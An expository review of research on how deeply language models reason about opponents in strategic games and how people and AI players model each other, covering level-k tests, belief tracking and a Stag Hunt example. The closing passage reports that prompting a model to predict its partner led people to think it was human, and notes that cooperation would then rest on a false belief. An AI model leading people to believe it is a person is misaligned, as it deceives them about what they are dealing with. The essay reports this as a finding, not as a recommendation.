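In 2025 Zhang, Mao and co-authors published K-level reasoning, a method that prompts a model to reason recursively in a game. The model predicts what an opponent reasoning one step shallower would do, then chooses the best response. To go deeper, it applies the same procedure to the opponent's prediction.

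A model's moves may not show whether such a prompt worked. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example based on a negotiation game from the 2025 paper. Two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims the books, a level-1 player's best response is to claim everything else. A level-2 player's best response to that is to claim the books, so an observer cannot tell the level-2 player from the level-0 one.

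Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which players who reason to different depths choose different actions. In one, a version of the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and so on down to a level-10 player, who asks for 50 and attributes nine nested mental states.

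A model could get that sequence right by repeatedly subtracting 2, so the researchers also made a game for five players in a ring, who each ask for between 1 and 20. A player earns 10 extra for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or 3 extra for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If both neighbours ask for 20, the best response is 17. The best response to 17 is 14, and the best response to 14 is 11. But if both neighbours ask for 11, asking for 8 earns 18 (8 plus 10), while asking for 18 earns 21 (18 plus 3). The sequence therefore jumps from 11 to 18, and it takes ten steps to repeat.

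They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some trials described the opponent's depth, while in others the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, averaged over ten depths.

| Game | Knowing the opponent's depth | Seeing 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
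| Dividing a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score in every row of the middle column, but it was within one step of the right depth at least 91 per cent of the time. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, although the steps it took were correct. Since researchers disagree about where to start counting, stopping short could reflect a different reading of "level 5" rather than a failure to reason.

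Both this study and You and colleagues' tested Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the games, when given the opponent's depth, the two models chose correctly in 71 to 91 per cent of trials, at depths of up to nine nested mental states. In the stories, DeepSeek scored 14.5 per cent at level 4. Some of this difference must come from the reasoning mode, which was on for the games and off for the stories. But the games are also easier because a model told that its opponent is at level 9 only has to carry one number from each step to the next, whereas in a story it has to keep track of which of several conflicting beliefs belongs to whom.

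### Beliefs, recall or calculation?

A language model that makes the same choice as a level-3 player may be modelling the opponent's beliefs, calculating a sequence of best responses, or repeating material about a famous game from its training data.

There is good evidence that models rely on recall when they play familiar games. Zhang and Sarkar cite one study in which models did much worse when random payoff tables replaced games with well-known names, and another in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs made it wrong. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and then keep using it.

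Teo tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, larger versions mostly guessed lower, as if they took more reasoning steps, but the largest guessed 44.44 almost every time. A level-k player who starts from 50 would guess 33.3 or 22.2, not 44.44. Two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.44, so the model may have started from 100, the highest possible average, or remembered an explanation that starts there.

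The models then played a ten-round game in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a player who cares only about their own tokens should give nothing. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but it hardly ever cut its contribution in a round announced as the last. It seemed to respond to whether the game had a fixed end without working backwards from that end.

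This working draft covers a single family of small models, and Teo notes that another study found last-round defection in larger ones. Teo also treats it as a sign of strategic depth when a model tends to match what others give. The best response in this game is to give nothing whatever the others do, so matching them is not evidence of deeper reasoning and may instead reflect fairness or imitation.

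Recall of particular games cannot fully explain how well language models play. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 new two-player card games with betting. The researchers wrote a program to generate the games, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them before. In about 40,000 matches between the models, GPT-6 Astra came first, though not clearly ahead of the next three. In the 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, the leading models did about as well as equilibrium play.

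Their success is better evidence of calculation than of mind-reading. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, and a player can follow it without thinking about the opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models earned about 0.7 chips more per game when they could read the opponent's strategy. Without that access, reasoning about the opponent did not yet help.

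### Adjusting to an opponent

A model that tracks its opponent's reasoning should change how many steps it reasons when the opponent changes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rock-paper-scissors, replacing the names of the moves with letters so that models would not rely on habits from the familiar game. Each opponent was a program that used zero, one or two steps of reasoning and played 40 rounds.

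GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three programs. It did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Judging by a statistical analysis of its choices, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than its opponent, which people did reliably only against the simplest program. Against the most sophisticated program, GPT-5's choices fitted those of a player who takes three steps, which is level 2 mind-reading.

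This is the best evidence here that a model adapts its depth of reasoning to its opponent. But GPT-5 may have learned how each program reacted to past moves and predicted its moves without considering what it believed. The comparison with people was also uneven, because people had three seconds for each choice and thought they were playing a person, while GPT-5 could reason at length with a record of the earlier rounds.

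The same researchers' second game shows that a prompt can improve results without improving mind-reading. The player is an employee who wants to work when the employer inspects and shirk when the employer does not. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would react to it. With an ordinary prompt, a DeepSeek model shirked in almost every round and earned 0.36 points a round, against 0.55 for people. Sohail and colleagues then asked it to predict the employer's choice first, and its prediction determined its action. It now earned 0.50 points, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more, although its predictions were worse than chance. Both probably gained mainly because they stopped repeating the same choice, which had made them easy to exploit. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and it did about as well as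 people.

Zhang and Sarkar looked for belief modelling in what the models wrote. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from past moves, each was more accurate in trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy was 21 per cent with such a remark and 10 per cent without. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 made these remarks in only 6 per cent of trials, against 66 per cent for DeepSeek, and was slightly more accurate overall. Models may therefore make these remarks more often in trials they find easier. A model's written reasoning also does not necessarily describe how it reached its answer.

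### Do deeper models cooperate better?

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven models played a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma with one another and could make promises. They cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of moves overall, and in about 90 per cent in the last five rounds. The models did not know when the game would end, so they could not have used backward induction, and their cooperation does not show that their reasoning was shallow.

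In the uncorrected records, cooperation falls to about 76 per cent, but most of that decline comes from a technical fault. The researchers had limited the length of each reply, and one model, Kimi K2, often reached the limit during its hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded these empty replies, which made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, as defections.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the same fault in a bluffing game, where a player draws a number from 1 to 6 and may claim a higher one. Empty replies counted as honest, which made the language models seem to approach an equilibrium rate of bluffing. That rate later turned out to be wrong for this game. In the corrected data, a language model's own average rate of bluffing predicted its choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models they tried. Wording also affected GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed on low numbers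 8 per cent of the time under the original instructions and about 66 per cent under two plainer descriptions of the same payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under all three.

More reasoning can reduce cooperation. Teo cites two 2025 studies in which models trained to reason contributed less to a common pot than other models, though a model can work out without mind-reading that giving nothing earns it the most. Teo also cites a study in which a capable model did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but badly in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game.

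None of these experiments fixed the depth of each model, so they cannot show whether partners of equal depth cooperate better than a deeper model paired with a shallower one. In simulations of simpler agents, the best pairing depended on the task, and adding a level to one partner sometimes made a pair fail more often. Researchers could test such pairings in language models by prompting each partner to take a set number of reasoning steps. They would need to check that the prompt changed only the depth, since asking DeepSeek for a prediction changed how it played even though the predictions were useless.

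## What happens when people and AI systems model each other?

The simulated agents that played rock-paper-scissors predicted an opponent's move by working out what they would do in its place. People often do the same with each other, and it works fairly well because other people tend to want and notice similar things. It is less reliable in a group that mixes people and language models, because the two may reason to different depths and make different choices in the same position.

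People also vary more than copies of a model do. People differed widely in how they played the employer game that Sohail and colleagues used, but the researchers found that separate runs of one model with one prompt were nearly alike. A person can therefore learn a good deal about the next copy from playing one, much more than a model can learn about the next person from playing someone else.

People may still judge models as they would judge each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research in which people misjudged how well a language model would do on new questions, because they generalised from its answers as if it had a person's pattern of expertise. They also changed their opinion of a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

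### What people expect of an AI player

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid 72 students to play the guessing game in groups of three. The target was again two thirds of the average. The winner received £3, and tied players split it. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

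| | Against two students | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share who guessed 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, and about 38 per cent guessed higher, by 7 points on average. Much of the overall change came from students who switched to 0, the equilibrium.

Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. This reason is odd because the prize is £3 however many people share it.

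Students who did well on separate tests of strategic reasoning seemed more likely to choose 0 against the models (36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the rest). That difference could be due to chance, and Barak and Costa-Gomes give inconsistent figures for how many students did well on the tests.

Practice may also explain part of the shift, because everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. When that session is excluded, the average guess fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. The share who chose 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but with so few students this is also inconclusive.

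The students who expected the models to guess 0 were badly wrong. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, the versions in the experiment, both guessed 50. But the mistake did not hurt the students. If two players guess 50 and the third guesses 0, the average is 33.3 and two thirds of it is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. Against four such models, the target would have been 26.7 and a guess of 0 would have lost. People can therefore win with a false belief about an AI player, and so have no reason to correct it.

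Newer models may fit the students' expectations better. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments that compare models with people, reports that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, though they have trouble with some coordination games. But expecting an AI to be "rational and cooperative" can still lead players to opposite predictions, because in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma the equilibrium move is to defect.

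### What language models expect of people

Models also change their guesses depending on who they think they are playing. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the guessing game against people, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you". Each model answered 50 times in each condition. Twenty-one guessed reliably lower against AI models than against people. The typical guess in this group was 20 against people and 0 against other AI models. GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 against every opponent, as it had against the students.

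Kim calls this adjustment self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AI models, and other AI models above people. The difference between AI models and people is large, but for 13 of the 21 models, the typical guess was the same whether or not the other AI models were described as "like you". A model could also make these adjustments without self-awareness, because its training data describe computers as more rational than people.

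A guess of 20 is sensible against people like those in these experiments. Two thirds of the students' average of 29 is about 19, and the target in Nagel's experiment was about 25. The guess therefore does not show that models overestimate human reasoning.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, reached a stronger conclusion after giving five models 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments. Because the models usually guessed lower than the original players had, they inferred that the models see their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. But a lower guess may simply be a better response to the same opponents. To find out what a model expects, we can divide its guess by the fraction in the rules. A model that guesses 20 when the target is two thirds of the average seems to expect an average of about 30. The table applies this to three of the games,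 each with about 18 players. (It assumes that each model chose a best response and ignores the small effect of its own guess on the average.)

| | Students, two thirds of the average | Students, half the average | Economics students, two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual human average** | 36.7 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
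| GPT-4o mini | 33.4 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2 | 4.0 | 23.9 |

In the first game, all five models expected lower guesses than people made, so they overestimated how far people reason. In the third game, four of the five expected higher guesses than people made. Only Llama overestimated people's reasoning in all three games, and the GPT models seemed to underestimate it in two. The instructions told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been imitating a student rather than trying to beat one.

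The evidence is clearer that models assume too much rationality when they predict individual choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions of which of two gambles people would choose with people's real choices on nearly 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had done than its predictions for people were.

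People make a similar mistake about each other. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer a person's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated almost perfectly with those of human observers (0.97). Models may therefore have learned how people explain choices better than how people make them.

These were gambles with no other players, and the models date from 2024. The results concern the assumption of rationality that deeper reasoning in a game depends on, but they do not show what models think people believe about one another. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests this more directly by having models play the guessing game against recorded human guesses. It notes that most earlier work had models play against other models.

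### Do deeper agents draw people into deeper reasoning?

How deeply a person reasons about another's thinking may depend on the software they face. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij also had people negotiate in Colored Trails with agents that used different orders of theory of mind. When their software partner could use second-order theory of mind, people used it too, without being told to. This may let them avoid the smaller share that order-1 agents usually got from order-2 partners in the simulations.

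People have reasoned more deeply in the Mod game, a much larger version of rock-paper-scissors. When they knew they were facing agents using second- or third-order theory of mind, they used up to fourth-order theory of mind, which improved their results. In experiments with other games, people have usually reasoned less deeply.

People adapted less well in Sohail and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors than in the Mod game. They thought the program was a person, so they had no reason to expect it to reason at a fixed depth. Still, by the end of play, 80 people whose choices suggested the deepest reasoning seemed to recognise each program's depth better than chance, but less accurately than GPT-5. Knowing about the opponent may have helped people in the Mod game, but we can't tell how much because the rules were also different.

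### An agent that tracks what a person thinks it knows

An AI system can also try to correct a person's beliefs about it. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a software learner that does this while a person teaches it a rule for sorting cards that differ in colour, shape, number and fill. One possible rule puts red cards in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either.

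Suppose Ann teaches this rule by putting red diamonds in bin 1 and blue ovals in bin 2. She may think the learner now knows the rule is about colour, but the cards fit a rule about shape equally well. A red oval in bin 1 would show that ovals don't have to go in bin 2. Ann may not think of placing one, because people tend to choose examples that resemble the rule they have in mind. They may also expect the learner's remarks to be about that rule, which makes it harder to notice the learner's doubts.

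The learner uses the framework of interactive POMDPs to keep several models of Ann, which differ in how prone she is to these biases. After each card, it gives more weight to the models that predicted her choice. Each model also estimates what Ann thinks the learner believes, which is level 2 mind-reading. The learner compares this estimate with what it actually believes. If the gap is large enough, the learner tells Ann that she seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that shape is still possible. Otherwise, it makes one remark about something it is unsure of. The learner uses the framework only to track beliefs, not to plan ahead, which avoids most of the computation.

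Callaghan and colleagues analysed results from 30 people, who each taught this learner and two others that did not model the teacher's mind. Teachers could earn an extra dollar by stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule. To make the comparison fairer, one of the simpler learners made two remarks whenever the level 2 model would have, and the other made two remarks at random times.

People chose more informative cards after two remarks from the level 2 learner than after two from either of the other learners. Timing also seemed to matter, since after single remarks people chose better cards for the two learners that used the level 2 model's timing than for the one with random timing. They also rated the level 2 learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.6 on average compared with 3.1 for each of the others.

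The teachers benefited less than these results might suggest. There was only weak evidence that they needed fewer cards, and the sessions did not become reliably shorter. They also did not become more confident that they understood what the learner knew, and many could not tell the three learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show larger benefits. The task was also fully cooperative, so the learner had no reason to mislead its teacher.

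### When one side underestimates the other

A person's low opinion of an AI system can prevent cooperation even if the system understands that person perfectly. Suppose Ann, a person, and Bob, an AI agent, play the Stag Hunt with the usual payoffs. Each would hunt stag if the other were at least 6/11 likely to do so. But Ann has seen similar programs make silly mistakes, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Bob is a simple program that always hunts hare, so she puts the chance that Bob hunts stag at 40 per cent at most. Hunting stag would give her an expected payoff of at most 2.2 × 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.32, so she hunts hare. Bob correctly works out what she thinks of it, expects her to hunt hare and does the same, so both get 0 instead of the 1 each they would have got by hunting stag.

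Bob's mind-reading saves it from losing 1.2 by hunting stag alone, but also hides Ann's mistake from her. She sees Bob hunt hare, which is what she would expect from a simple program. If they play again and make the same choices, she will have even less reason to change her mind.

None of the experiments described here had people play the Stag Hunt with a partner they knew to be an AI, so the evidence on how to solve this problem is indirect. One option is to tell Ann that Bob hunts stag whenever it expects her to. But unless Bob knows that she believes this, it will still expect her to hunt hare. If Bob deals with many people and only half of them believe what they hear about it, it should keep hunting hare, because a half is below 6/11.

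The content of the disclosure also matters. Barak and Costa-Gomes told students only which models they would face, and some students then expected the models to reason far more than they did. Chen and colleagues gave a fuller description of their computer players' aims and beliefs, and more students made choices consistent with deep reasoning. These results support telling people how a system chooses instead of just calling it an AI, but neither experiment tested whether disclosure helps people cooperate.

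Bob could also send Ann the message "stag". With these payoffs it gains nothing by lying, so Ann has no strategic reason to distrust the message, but she may still doubt that a simple program means anything by it. Feedback on her particular mistake, like the card-sorting learner's feedback, would be better evidence that Bob has understood the situation. Callaghan and colleagues showed that such feedback can improve what people do. But Ann needs more confidence in her partner, and the feedback did not reliably increase the teachers' confidence.

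Repeated play could help if Bob accepts an early loss. If it hunts stag in the first round although it expects Ann to hunt hare, it loses 1.2, but Ann can then rule out that Bob is a program that always hunts hare. If she hunts stag from then on, Bob recovers its loss within two more rounds. In practice, one good move may not be enough, since people seem to learn more from a model's mistakes than from its successes. Models may not adapt well either. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared people and models in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Models, like people, cooperated more when they might meet again, but they followed such rules more rigidly and responded less to changes during the game.

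Designers can also prompt a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this improved coordination and made human participants more likely to think they were playing with another person. If Ann thought Bob was a person, her low opinion of programs would no longer stop her from hunting stag. But she would then be cooperating because of a false belief, and telling her that Bob is an AI could make her stop.
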